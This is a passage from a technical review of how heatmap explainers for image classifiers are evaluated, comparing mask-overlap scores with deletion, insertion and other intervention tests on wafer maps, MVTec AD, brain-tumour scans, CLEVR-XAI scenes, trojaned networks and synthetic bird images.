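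Mask correlation and deletion AUC put the four rows in the same order, but Jia and colleagues don't treat the correlation as a substitute for deletion. They write that the correlation is "not used as a causal faithfulness metric" and measures only spatial alignment with the failing dies.

They also ran three controls on one training run of each network. The first deleted pixels in random order, the second replaced the network's usual explainer with RISE, and the third filled deleted pixels with a blurred copy of the wafer instead of zeros. All the numbers below are deletion AUCs.

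| Network | Usual heatmap, zero fill | Random order, zero fill | RISE, zero fill | Usual heatmap, blur fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18 | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

Grad-CAM does about as well as shuffled pixels on ResNet18 and DenseNet121, and only slightly better on Swin-Tiny. So the matching order in the first table comes from one explainer that worked and three that largely failed, and the order among those three means little.

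ResNet18 loses confidence quickly when pixels are deleted in the order RISE ranks them, so it depends on pixels that Grad-CAM missed. The mask correlation of 0.037 therefore reflects Grad-CAM's failure and is not evidence that ResNet18 ignores the defects. The choice of explainer also matters on ViT-Tiny, where Grad-CAM gets a deletion AUC of 0.492 and rollout gets 0.221.

(RISE does have a head start in this test, because zero-fill deletion alters the wafer in much the same way as RISE's own darkening.)

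Jia and colleagues report no mask correlation for RISE, although RISE has the best deletion AUC on every network. A mask correlation above rollout's 0.318 would strengthen the case for using mask correlation as a substitute for an intervention test. A lower one, which is possible because RISE used coarse 8 by 8 grids, would mean that the most faithful heatmaps are not the best aligned with the masks. The closest thing to evidence is a single "Center" wafer, where DenseNet121's Grad-CAM map is brightest in the lower left, while an occlusion map for the same network highlights the middle, where the defects are.

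### Are the small correlations different from zero?

Jia and colleagues call the ResNet18 and DenseNet121 correlations "statistically indistinguishable from zero". They seem to have compared each average with its standard deviation, which for ResNet18 means 0.037 against 0.105. But the standard deviation describes how much individual wafers differ from one another. The uncertainty of the average is the standard error, which is much smaller. With 594 independent wafers it would be

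$$\frac{0.105}{\sqrt{594}} = 0.0043,$$

so the ResNet18 average would lie 8.6 standard errors above zero.

However, the 594 results are not independent. They come from three trained networks, and if all three were given the same 198 wafers, the results cover only those 198. The last column below is based on the cautious assumption that the repeats add no information.

| Network | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard errors above zero, if n = 594 | Standard errors above zero, if n = 198 |
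|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 0.318 | 0.209 | 37 | 21 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.042 | 0.105 | 9.7 | 5.6 |
| ResNet18 | 0.037 | 0.105 | 8.6 | 5.0 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.015 | 0.126 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

For these particular trained networks, the ResNet18 and Swin-Tiny averages are very probably above zero, but it is doubtful whether DenseNet121's is. A claim about newly trained networks would rest on only three averages per architecture. ResNet18's 0.037 would then be significant only if the standard deviation of its three averages were below about 0.015, and Jia and colleagues don't report those averages.

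Still, their practical conclusion is sound. ResNet18's Grad-CAM maps show nearly the same blob in the upper left of every wafer, regardless of class. Such a map doesn't show where the defects are on a particular wafer, so its small positive correlation must come mostly from patterns that many wafers share. The correlation obtained with heatmaps from other wafers would be a better benchmark than zero. The same control would be useful for rollout, whose maps also have recurring bright spots near the wafer's edge, although their other bright spots move with the defects.

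The correlation of 0.318 is also hard to judge because the maximum possible correlation depends on the fraction of the image that the mask covers, which the study doesn't give. If failing dies cover 5% of the image, 0.318 corresponds to a mask AUC of about 0.92, which is excellent. If they cover 30%, it corresponds to 0.70.

### Zero fill erases the defects

On this dataset, the mask correlation and zero-fill deletion must agree to some extent, because the mask marks the failing dies and the zero fill erases them. If a tenth of the pixels are failing dies and the mask itself is used as the heatmap, the mask correlation is 1, and deletion in the heatmap's order removes every defect within the first tenth of the test. A network that recognises patterns of failing dies will lose its evidence almost at once, so the heatmap will also score well on deletion, with a low AUC.

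Zero-fill deletion, like the mask correlation, gives a worse score to a heatmap that is bright in the empty corners of the square, because those corners are already zero and setting them to zero changes nothing.

The blur fill replaces each deleted die with a weighted average of its surroundings. In the middle of a clump, the surrounding dies are also failing, so much of the clump may remain. Jia and colleagues suggest that this is why rollout does badly in the last column of the controls table. ResNet18, which has nearly the worst heatmaps by mask correlation, now has the best deletion AUC. Only the fill has changed, so the mask correlations are the same as before, but they no longer agree with the deletion scores.

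ResNet18's heatmaps may still be poor. The study has no random-order baseline for the blur fill, and a blob that hardly changes between wafers might do no better than shuffled pixels there too. The zero fill, which Jia and colleagues prefer for wafers, is also a reasonable choice because it removes the evidence completely. But it leaves holes that real wafers don't have, and the study doesn't try filling with passing dies, which would avoid them.

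Even with the zero fill, the agreement depends on which intervention score is used. Swin-Tiny ranks second on mask correlation and deletion AUC but last on insertion AUC. Removing only the top 5% of pixels lowers average confidence by 0.362 for ViT-Tiny, 0.106 for DenseNet121, 0.034 for Swin-Tiny and 0.029 for ResNet18. DenseNet121 therefore ranks second on this measure, although it is last on both mask correlation and deletion AUC.

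The results by class are hard to interpret. Judging by eye from one wafer per class, Jia and colleagues found that rollout marks the defects clearly on "Loc" wafers, which have one local clump, but scatters its bright spots on "Donut" wafers. Yet rollout's deletion AUC is much better on "Donut" (0.091) than on "Loc" (0.246), probably in part because deletion lowers the network's score more easily for some classes than for others. DenseNet121's Grad-CAM, which is no better than chance overall, also scores better on "Donut" (0.384) than on "Loc" (0.745). A wafer with no pattern still has none after its failing dies are deleted, so a good network should still classify it as "None". The deletion AUCs for that class, 0.593 with rollout and 0.873 with DenseNet121's Grad-CAM, are therefore weak evidence against either explainer.

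The study does rule out accuracy as an explanation. ViT-Tiny is the least accurate of the four networks, and a weaker network might rely on fewer pixels and so look easier to explain. The pattern is almost the same on the 140 wafers that all four networks classified correctly, where the deletion AUCs were 0.216 for ViT-Tiny, 0.452 for Swin-Tiny, 0.499 for ResNet18 and 0.554 for DenseNet121.

### The best overlap and the worst deletion score

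Jia and colleagues then repeated the comparison on the product photographs of MVTec AD. This time they started with networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained each network once to tell good products from defective ones. They scored the heatmaps against the masks by IoU instead of rank correlation. They report 200 defective test photographs, although the stated test share, 15% of the 1,258 defective photographs, would be about 189.

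| Network | Explainer | IoU with the defect (higher is better) | Deletion AUC (lower is better) | Insertion AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | Rollout | 0.244 | 0.770 | 0.855 |
| | RISE | 0.116 | 0.656 | 0.792 |
| Swin-Tiny | Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.509 | 0.909 |
| | RISE | 0.162 | 0.709 | 0.927 |
| ResNet18 | Grad-CAM | 0.133 | 0.413 | 0.846 |
| | RISE | 0.165 | 0.886 | 0.905 |
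| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 0.141 | 0.671 | 0.944 |
| | RISE | 0.206 | 0.938 | 0.937 |

For wafers, rollout on ViT-Tiny was the best of the usual explainers on both measures. Here it has the best IoU of the four but the worst deletion AUC. Jia and colleagues conclude that overlap with the defect and faithfulness to the model are not interchangeable.

Comparing different networks mixes the effect of the network with that of the explainer, so it is more informative to compare RISE with Grad-CAM or rollout on each network. On all four networks, the explainer with the higher IoU has the worse deletion AUC. It has the better insertion score on three, and the two explainers nearly tie on the fourth.

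#### An IoU that is too high for its threshold

The IoU figures themselves need checking. According to the study's settings, the brightest half of each heatmap counts as the highlighted region. If a mask covers a share $p$ of the photograph, with $p$ at most one half, the overlap can't exceed $p$, and the union can't be smaller than one half. So

$$\text{IoU} \le \frac{p}{0.5} = 2p.$$

A perfect heatmap for a defect covering 5% of the photograph would score only 0.10. The masks must cover at least 12.2% of the photograph on average for rollout to average 0.244, even if the brighter half of every heatmap contains the entire defect.

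An average of 12.2% is high for this dataset. *AUPIMO* (2024), a paper on measuring defect detection, reports that most MVTec AD defects cover between 0.1% and 10% of the image. But it counts each connected region separately, and one photograph can contain several, so the average is still possible. Ties could also matter, because if many pixels share the middle value, the region above the threshold can be much smaller than half the image, which raises the ceiling. The code may also have applied a different threshold from the one in the settings.

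If the masks did average 12.2%, a random heatmap would score up to about 0.11. Swin-Tiny's Grad-CAM, at 0.102, would be no better than chance, while rollout would be perfect by this measure. Rollout's higher IoU may well reflect better placement, since all the heatmaps are scored against the same masks, but 0.244 shouldn't be read as a typical "24% overlap".

#### A blank photograph that counts as defective

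The deletion scores also have a problem, because a network can give the target class a high probability even when the image is blank. In a follow-up on 50 photographs, Jia and colleagues ran RISE with finer grids, and one setting on ViT-Tiny gave a deletion AUC of 0.989. The last point on every deletion curve is the probability for an all-zero image. With 20 steps and the usual trapezoid rule, this point accounts for 2.5% of the area. If that probability were 0, the AUC could be at most 0.975, so an AUC of 0.989 requires a probability of at least 0.56.

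The test photographs all show defects, so ViT-Tiny apparently classifies a blank image as defective. This is plausible because a large uniform patch in a photograph of leather does look like damage. Zero fill, which removed the defects from the wafers, may therefore add what look like defects to these photographs. The class probability can then stay high however well the heatmap ranks the pixels.

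This may also explain why deletion and insertion AUC are both above 0.88 for RISE on ResNet18 and DenseNet121. A network that stays confident about most half-blank photographs will score high on both tests, whatever order the pixels are deleted or inserted in. A random-order baseline would have shown how much of each score came from the heatmap, but Jia and colleagues report none for MVTec AD.

The MVTec AD results are good evidence that IoU can't predict deletion AUC. They are weaker evidence that rollout is unfaithful to ViT-Tiny, because the deletion test probably didn't measure faithfulness well on that network.

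### Better placed heatmaps on brain scans

Akter and colleagues changed how a network was trained and asked whether its heatmaps became better placed, more faithful, or both. They trained ResNet-50 networks to distinguish three types of brain tumour on the 3,064 slices with radiologists' outlines. They trained one version normally and the other with an added penalty, Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC), which encourages the heatmap to transform in the same way as the image. For example, flipping a scan should also flip its heatmap.

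For each image $x_i$ in a batch, with Grad-CAM map $g_i(x_i)$ for its predicted class and a random crop or flip $T_i$, the penalty is

$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\operatorname{sim}(T_i(g_i(x_i)),\, g_i(T_i(x_i)))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\operatorname{sim}(T_i(g_i(x_i)),\, g_j(T_j(x_j)))/\tau\big)}.$$

Here $\operatorname{sim}$ is the cosine similarity of two heatmaps, and the constant $\tau$ controls how strongly differences count. The penalty is small when the transformed heatmap resembles the heatmap of the transformed image and doesn't resemble the heatmaps of other images. The formula doesn't use a tumour mask. As Akter and colleagues point out, the penalty could also be small if the heatmap consistently highlighted a shortcut.

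They divided the patients into five groups and tested on each group in turn. The table gives the averages, with standard deviations over the five groups. To compute IROF, the last score, they divided each scan into 70 patches and removed them in order of average brightness.

| Score | Ordinary training | With CGC |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game (higher is better) | 27.2% ± 3.8 | 36.0% ± 4.0 |
| Relevance mass accuracy (higher is better) | 11.2% ± 1.6 | 18.0% ± 2.7 |
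| Deletion AUC (lower is better) | 0.36 ± 0.07 | 0.41 ± 0.07 |
| Insertion AUC (higher is better) | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.07 |
| IROF (higher is better) | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.07 |

Both mask scores improved, but the three tests that alter the scan gave conflicting results. Someone could easily report this as "better localisation, worse faithfulness" by quoting only the deletion AUC, or as "better at everything" by quoting only insertion.

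By a rough calculation from the standard deviations, the gain in the pointing game is about 3.6 standard errors and the gain in relevance mass is about 4.9, while deletion and insertion each change by only a little over one. This calculation treats the ten averages as independent, which they aren't quite, because the training groups overlap. So the study found a clear gain in localisation but no detectable change in faithfulness. Akter and colleagues claim only that the perturbation tests show no consistent gain.

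The scores also differ by tumour type. For the network with ordinary training, pituitary tumours have much worse mask scores than the other type below, but a much better deletion AUC.

| Ordinary training | Pointing game | Relevance mass accuracy | Deletion AUC | Insertion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glioma | 25.0% | 10.5% | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Pituitary tumour | 7.1% | 3.2% | 0.07 | 0.43 |

The deletion and insertion AUCs are both low for pituitary tumours, so the network may stop predicting "pituitary" whenever a scan looks damaged, regardless of pixel order. This would be the opposite of the problem on MVTec AD, where damage seems to make the answer more likely. It also weakens the case that the heatmap is faithful and that the network recognises pituitary tumours from their surroundings.

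On meningiomas, the third type, CGC improved the deletion AUC from 0.69 to 0.41 but worsened the insertion AUC from 0.96 to 0.90. The overall deletion AUC got worse, so it must have got worse on the other two types combined.

The study is also limited to one dataset, one kind of network, one explainer and one random seed. It doesn't measure whether the heatmaps became more consistent under flips and crops, which was the purpose of the penalty. The tumour outlines are a doubtful guide to what the network uses, because there are also cues outside the tumour. The two columns describe different networks, and the mask scores can't show whether CGC made the network use the tumour more or moved the heatmap without changing much else.

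### Ten explainers on the same network

A cleaner comparison keeps the network fixed and changes only the explainer. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) compares ten methods related to Grad-CAM this way, including two versions of its own method, with one network for brain scans and another for everyday photographs. The mask scores cover 859 scans and 1,401 photographs, and the deletion and insertion scores cover 180 of each.

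One version of their method reads a single coarse layer of the network, and the other adds a finer layer. On brain scans, where tumours are small, the finer layer raised the pointing game score from 25.8% to 43.3%, but it worsened the deletion AUC from 0.453 to 0.510 and left insertion almost unchanged (0.845 and 0.847). On the photographs, the finer layer slightly improved all three scores.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues blame the deletion test for the bad result. They argue that deletion guided by a finely detailed heatmap removes scattered pixels, which damages a scan less than removing a solid block, so the score reflects the effects of altering medical images more than the quality of the heatmap. They may be right, and the insertion scores support their explanation. But they didn't try another fill or another way of grouping the pixels, so a less faithful heatmap could also explain the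 result.

For a broader check, we can use their published averages to rank the ten explainers by a mask score and by deletion AUC, then compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

| Rankings compared with deletion AUC | Brain scans, all ten | Brain scans, best eight | Photographs, all ten | Photographs, best eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 0.43 | −0.10 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
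| IoU | 0.43 | −0.10 | 0.21 | −0.52 |

The "best eight" exclude XGrad-CAM and Eigen-CAM, which do worst on nearly every score. On brain scans, the moderate agreement among all ten explainers comes entirely from these two. A mask score was enough to identify the explainers that had failed but did not help in choosing among the rest.

On photographs, the pointing game agrees almost perfectly with deletion AUC, but IoU does not, even though it uses the same heatmaps and boxes as the pointing game. The boxes cover 44% of the photograph on average, so a wide, blurry heatmap fills them better than a compact one. Grad-CAM++ has the best IoU of the ten methods (43%) but only the seventh-best deletion AUC. HiResCAM has the best deletion AUC, with an IoU of 35%.

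These correlations are rough because they come from only eight or ten closely related explainers, and they compare averages, not individual heatmaps. But the 0.95 matters as much as the −0.52, because a well-chosen mask score can closely track a deletion test when the target is large and central and the network presumably uses it.

### Evidence that lies off the mask

In the cases so far, a low mask score could always be the explainer's fault, but in the best-known case where it isn't, the classifier itself used the wrong evidence. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) examined an older kind of image classifier trained on a standard collection of photographs. The classifier's heatmaps for "horse" often highlighted a copyright tag in the bottom corner, which appeared in about a fifth of the collection's horse photographs. The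 classifier had learned to use the tag to identify horses. It stopped classifying the image as a horse when the researchers removed the tag, and it classified a photograph of a sports car as a horse when they pasted the tag onto it.

The edits make this case convincing because they show that the classifier was wrongly relying on the text, as the heatmap indicated. Without them, we could not rule out that the text was bright only because the explainer responds to any sharp lettering.

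Scoring the heatmap against a mask of the horse would have led to the opposite conclusion. Suppose the horse covers 30% of a photograph and the tag covers 1%. A heatmap with a 1 on the tag and a 0 everywhere else would have a correlation of −0.07 with the horse mask, while a wrong heatmap that traced the horse exactly would have a correlation of 1.

#### Context

Surroundings can be good evidence, even though a copyright tag is not. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suspect this is true of their brain scans. They divide the share of a heatmap's brightness inside the tumour by the tumour's share of the scan, so a ratio of 1 is chance. With the finer version of their method, the median ratio is 4.20 for meningiomas and 1.73 for gliomas, although the two types have outlines of similar size. Meningiomas have sharp edges, whereas gliomas grow into the surrounding tissue and can cause swelling outside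 the outline, which might well help to identify them. The study did not test this by erasing the swelling to see whether the model's answer changed.

A test that alters the image can still have this problem if it uses a mask to decide what counts as good. Sakib and colleagues remove the highest-ranked pixels inside and outside an object separately, and treat any effect from outside as "leakage". They divide it by the effect from inside, and a higher ratio counts against the explainer. Suppose a network recognises boats partly by the water. One heatmap ranks the water highest among the pixels outside the boat, and another ranks the sky highest. Removing the water changes the network's confidence and removing the sky doesn't, so the first heatmap gets a worse leakage score because it correctly identified pixels the network uses.

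Their results don't suggest that this happened much. The explainer they built by covering parts of the image and measuring the effect had the largest effect inside the object and the smallest outside it. The networks may have used little context for these objects. Still, when the effect outside the object is large, researchers should question the network before they mark down the explainer.

*GLIMPSE* also includes a case in which a vision-language model describes something that isn't in the picture. A faithful heatmap would mark whatever caused the error. People looking for the correct answer would have no reason to look there, so comparison with their attention maps would lower the heatmap's score.

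#### Evidence with no compact region

Sometimes there is no distinct region for a mask to outline. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built a detector for AI-generated photographs in online product reviews. A generated photograph can carry faint statistical traces over the whole frame. If a mask marks every generated pixel, it contains only ones, and the mask correlation is undefined.

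For comparison, they also used 200 real photographs in which an AI tool had changed one part, and they took the part it was told to change as the mask. They blurred regions in each heatmap's order and recorded how far the detector's score fell, compared with the fall for a random map. They measured agreement with the mask by average precision over pixels.

| Map | Fall in score beyond a random map, with 95% interval | Average precision against the mask |
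|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.176 (0.139 to 0.220) | 0.256 |
| Region ensemble (their own method) | 0.155 (0.124 to 0.193) | 0.466 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.119 (0.088 to 0.158) | 0.180 |
| Pooling decomposition (also their own) | 0.045 (0.019 to 0.073) | 0.138 |
| Blob in the centre | 0.037 (−0.055 to 0.098) | 0.462 |
| Edge detector | 0.015 (−0.009 to 0.040) | 0.380 |
| Random map | 0 | 0.170 |

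The blob in the centre, which doesn't use the detector, agrees with the mask almost as well as the best explainer and far better than occlusion. Under intervention, however, occlusion has one of the largest effects on the detector's score. Pooling decomposition agrees with the mask less well than a random map does, but it beats the random map under intervention.

The two scores are related, though. Across the 14 explainers with usable maps on nearly all the photographs, the rankings by the two scores have a Spearman correlation of 0.65. Including the centre blob and the edge detector lowers it to 0.39. Much of the disagreement comes from maps like these, which can score well against a mask without any information about the model.

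The mask isn't exact either, because the editing tools also changed pixels outside it. In the median photograph, 17.5% of the changed area lay outside the mask, and for one of the three tools it was 34.5%. A heatmap that correctly marked those pixels would get a lower score for doing so.

On 60 fully generated photographs, which could not have masks, eight of the 17 maps still scored better than the random one. The centre blob scored worse than random, so the middle of the frame mattered less to the detector than randomly chosen regions. Masks usually outline large central objects, which were a poor guide here to the evidence the detector used.

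Kuturin and colleagues avoid calling any of their maps faithful. All these results use blur as the fill. On an earlier version of the detector, replacing blur with the average colour reversed the sign of the advantage for their region-based methods, and they didn't repeat that check on the final version. The earlier detector also classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real. A heatmap has little to explain when a detector gives nearly the same answer to everything, and no map beat the random one on that detector.

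No mask would have revealed the file-format shortcut they found while building the detector, because a format's traces run through the whole image. Their real photographs had been saved as WebP and the generated ones as JPEG. An early detector separated the two almost perfectly, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.9999. When they saved the generated photographs in the same format as the real ones, the figure fell to 0.7254, which showed that the detector had mostly learned to recognise file formats.

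## Experiments in which the right answer is built in

A mask identifies the cause of a network's output if the network uses the pixels inside the mask and no others. With ordinary photographs, nobody knows whether this is true. Some researchers therefore design the images, the network or both to make it likely or even certain. A low mask score is then evidence against the explainer, and the strength of that evidence depends on how well the design ensures that the network uses only the pixels inside the mask.

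### Scenes in which one object holds the answer

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* uses computer-drawn scenes of three to ten solid objects on a plain grey surface. Each scene comes with about four simple questions, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. The drawing program records the position of every object, so it can produce an exact mask of the sphere. The tested network answers 98.2% of the 39,761 simple questions correctly.

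These masks are more trustworthy than outlines on photographs, partly because the grey surface looks the same in every scene and so provides no clue to the answer. The mask also changes with the question while the picture stays the same, so a centre blob or an edge detector, which produces only one map per scene, can't score well on every question.

The table gives the average share of a heatmap's brightness (the relevance mass accuracy) that falls on the object in question and the share that falls on any object.

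| Explainer | On the object in question | On any object |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Simple gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 |

Integrated gradients puts about a quarter of its brightness on the wrong objects and almost none on the surface. That quarter counts as an error in the score, but it may not be one, because the network has to tell the tiny cyan sphere apart from the large one beside it to find it, and may well use both.

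The paper checks this worry with questions about colour, because an object's colour can be read only from the object itself. The scores hardly changed, going from 0.85 to 0.87 for relevance propagation and from 0.71 to 0.70 for integrated gradients. The paper concludes that the network relies mainly on the target object whatever the question. However, this check uses heatmaps to judge the network, and the network still has to find the object before it can read the colour. Removing a neighbouring object and asking the question again would be a more direct test. The paper avoids altered images because networks can behave oddly on them, but that objection is weak here, since a scene drawn with one object fewer is still an ordinary scene.

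Another 100,000 questions are more complex and involve counting or comparing objects. The paper acknowledges that there is no single way to define which objects are relevant to these questions, and it makes four masks for each one. With the narrowest mask, relevance propagation scores 0.82 and integrated gradients scores 0.67. With a mask of every object that any step of the question picks out, the gap is smaller, with scores of 0.91 and 0.87.

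An explainer's settings affect its score even more than the mask does. For each explainer, the researchers chose the variant that scored best against these same masks, including one of ten ways to merge the three colour channels. Integrated gradients scores 0.27 with its usual black baseline and 0.71 with a grey one made from the average colour of the training images. Grey is a sensible baseline here because every scene has a grey background. Street photographs have no such obvious baseline, so the 0.71 probably doesn't carry over to them.

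The results also seem to contradict ROAR, in which integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than removing pixels at random. The CLEVR-XAI paper attributes the disagreement to ROAR's retraining. The objection is fair, but the studies also used different images, networks and settings, so both results could be correct.

### Planted triggers

A trojan is a behaviour planted in a network so that a particular trigger in the input produces a particular answer. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, planted several in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For each trigger, they pasted a 64 by 64 pixel patch onto one in every 3,000 training photographs, which measure 224 by 224, and changed the label. After this training, the network classified a photograph with a small smiley face on it as "bullfrog". Each of the four patches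 changed the answer on at least 85% of the photographs it was meant to work on. The ground-truth mask marks the patch, which covers 8.2% of the picture.

This links the mask to the network's behavior more firmly than the drawn scenes do, because the same photograph gets a different answer with and without the patch. It doesn't show which pixels of the patch matter, or whether *only* the patch matters. Two of the four triggers work on just one class. One of these, a green star, makes the network label wallets as orangutans, and the network was trained not to react to the star on other pictures. The orangutan label therefore depends on both the star and the wallet, so a faithful heatmap might mark both, and the wallet would count as an error when the heatmap is compared with the mask.

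Casper and colleagues tested 16 explainers on 100 photographs. They scaled each heatmap to run from −1 to 1 and measured its L1 distance from the mask (the average absolute difference over all pixels). Their baseline was a blank map of zeros. Most explainers did worse than the blank map almost every time, and only occlusion frequently beat it.

This sounds damning, so it helps to work out what beating a blank map requires. Write $h_i$ for the heatmap's value at pixel $i$ and $m$ for the number of pixels in the patch. The blank map differs from the mask by 1 at each of those $m$ pixels and by 0 elsewhere. The heatmap is closer to the mask if

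$$\sum_{\text{in}}(1-h_i)+\sum_{\text{out}}|h_i| < m, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \sum_{\text{out}}|h_i| < \sum_{\text{in}}h_i.$$

To beat a blank map, a heatmap without negative values must have more than half of its brightness on the patch. Suppose a heatmap has the value 1 on the patch and 0.1 everywhere else. Anyone would spot the patch at once, but the faint background covers so much of the picture that its total brightness exceeds the patch's. The heatmap's distance is therefore 0.092, which is worse than the blank map's 0.082. Casper and colleagues point out that a heatmap can be informative without covering exactly the patch. They add that the blank map is still a weak baseline, because a heatmap with a single bright pixel on the patch would beat it.

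Rank correlation would not have worked for this comparison, because the pixels of a blank map all tie, which leaves the score undefined. Mask AUC is defined for a blank map, but it measures something different from L1 distance. The heatmap with the faint background scores much better than the blank map on mask AUC (1 versus 0.5) but worse on L1 distance.

A later version of the paper replaced the L1 distance with Pearson's correlation, which is also undefined for a blank map, and kept only the edge detector as a baseline. The change of measure seems to have mattered. By L1 distance, most explainers beat the edge detector most of the time. By correlation, only occlusion beat it consistently, and five others did so on average by modest margins. The likely reason is that L1 distance penalises an edge map for being bright all over the photograph, while a correlation disregards overall brightness.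 (The later version also added a second network, so the measure wasn't the only change.)

This test uses natural photographs with artificial triggers. Planting a trojan tends to create a very strong link between the trigger and the answer, and Casper and colleagues caution that triggers may be much easier to find than faults that arise by themselves. An explainer that misses a smiley-face trigger is therefore unlikely to do better on a subtle shortcut. Occlusion's success is less reassuring than it looks, because sliding a grey square over an image is close to the ideal way to find a patch of roughly the same size. Casper and colleagues note that occlusion struggles with features that are very small, very large or spread over several places.

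### Grids with the connections cut

Even with a planted trigger, the rest of the photograph can affect the output. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele) prevents this by changing the network's connections.

The experiment builds on an existing test that arranges four photographs of different classes in a 2 by 2 grid. The heatmap for the class in the top left should be bright there, and the test's score is the share of positive brightness that falls in that quarter, with 0.25 as chance. But the network processes the whole grid. If the top left and bottom right show dogs of different breeds, the dog in the bottom right may well raise the network's score for the top-left breed, and a heatmap that marks both dogs may be right.

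In their stricter version, DiFull, each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own final classifier. The other three photographs cannot influence that classifier's output, so any brightness on them is wrong. This holds whatever the network has learned, so the test needs no assumptions about its accuracy or about what the backgrounds reveal. Rao and colleagues also put a second photograph of the same class in the bottom right, to catch explainers that mark anything resembling the class.

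Grad-CAM had this problem because it applies each feature map's average gradient at every position. In the wired grid, the gradient is zero on the other three photographs, but the average over the whole grid is not. The dog in the top left gives a positive weight to a feature map that responds to floppy ears, so the dog in the bottom right lights up too. Layer-CAM, a variant that doesn't average the gradient, avoids this.

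This failure is a real flaw in the method, but the experiment's wiring creates the conditions for it. In a standard ResNet, the last step before the class scores gives every position the same weight, so the gradient is the same at every position and averaging it loses nothing. The error should therefore appear only in networks whose final layers treat positions differently, such as the original VGG with its fully connected layers.

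Explainers that compute gradients at the pixels scored almost perfectly on DiFull, because the gradient of the output with respect to a disconnected photograph is exactly zero. On the ordinary grid, the same explainers were close to chance. DiFull tests only whether a heatmap stays inside the correct photograph, so a heatmap of pure noise there and zero elsewhere would score perfectly. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't show whether a heatmap is accurate within the correct cell, which is what a radiologist or a factory engineer would want to know.

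RISE did poorly on both grids. It attributes to a pixel confidence that came from other photographs visible at the same time. With 1,000 random masks, some of this error remained, and only about half of RISE's heatmaps on the wired grid were well placed.

Grids also show how much a comparison depends on the layer. Grad-CAM usually explains only the last part of a network, which is easier than tracing the output back to the pixels. When Rao and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the final layer as well, it did about as well as Grad-CAM on the ordinary grid. Blurring the heatmap also raised its score at the pixels, and on VGG11 the blurred version beat Grad-CAM. But the blur was 257 pixels wide, wider than each 224-pixel photograph in the grid, so the blurred heatmap can identify the right photograph but little else.

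### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) measures what the network uses instead of assuming it or building it in. The dataset contains 50 species of artificial bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. A program draws the birds, so it can redraw a bird without its beak, from the same angle and in the same light. The drop in the network's score for the species measures the beak's importance, and a good heatmap should rank the parts by importance measured this way.

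This is an intervention, and it avoids most of the problems caused by grey squares and blurred patches because the network's training images include birds with missing parts. If the remaining parts fit several species, the training label divides the probability equally among those species.

The birds also show why a single mask may be too strict even when the images are fully controlled. Each bird combines one of 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings. This allows 2,592 different birds, but only 50 of them are species. By a rough calculation, the tail and wings alone would identify about four species in ten. A network could classify those species correctly without using the beak, and a mask of the whole bird would then wrongly mark the beak as relevant. Hesse and colleagues therefore accept, in one of their tests, any set of parts that is enough to identify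 the species. They compare the heatmap with whichever of these sets it overlaps most, and leave out birds that the network misclassified.

Measuring importance by removing one part at a time still assumes that the network processes each part separately, so two parts that can replace each other both look unimportant. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge this assumption but argue that it is acceptable for now because most heatmaps also give each feature a separate importance.

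Hesse and colleagues also tried more realistic images, with photographic backgrounds and textured parts. Their results were largely unchanged because the networks learned to ignore the additions. This is modest evidence that the results don't depend only on the drawings being plain. A bigger obstacle to using natural images is that nobody can cleanly remove the beak from a photograph of a real bird, and few networks in use have trained on birds without beaks.

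### Which scores track the known answer?

Researchers can also use a known answer to test the scores that people rely on when they have no mask. Domeniconi and colleagues did this with their shapes pasted onto crowded scenes. They trained four networks and ran ten explainers on each. They took a heatmap's cosine similarity to the mask as its true quality. This similarity is 1 if the heatmap is proportional to the mask and 0 if the two don't overlap. They then checked which mask-free scores rose and fell with this quality.

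Average Drop, a widely used score, tracked it worst. This score multiplies the picture by the heatmap, which blackens the picture where the heatmap is dark, and measures how far the network's confidence falls. A heatmap that is white everywhere leaves the picture intact and gets the best possible score. A map that is uniformly grey apart from two pixels has much the same effect, and on 1,000 ImageNet photographs it scored about as well on Average Drop as the output of real explainers.

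ROAD, which removes pixels in the heatmap's order and fills the holes so that they don't stand out, did much better. ROAD is an intervention that runs the network on the altered images and uses no mask. Mask-based and intervention-based scores can evidently agree when the mask marks what the network uses.

The best score on the shapes was ARCC, which Domeniconi and colleagues designed. It is the harmonic mean of the heatmap's ROAD score, compactness and consistency. Consistency is the correlation between the heatmap and a second one made after multiplying the picture by the first. On FunnyBirds, where the true quality came from tests on the birds' parts, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well.

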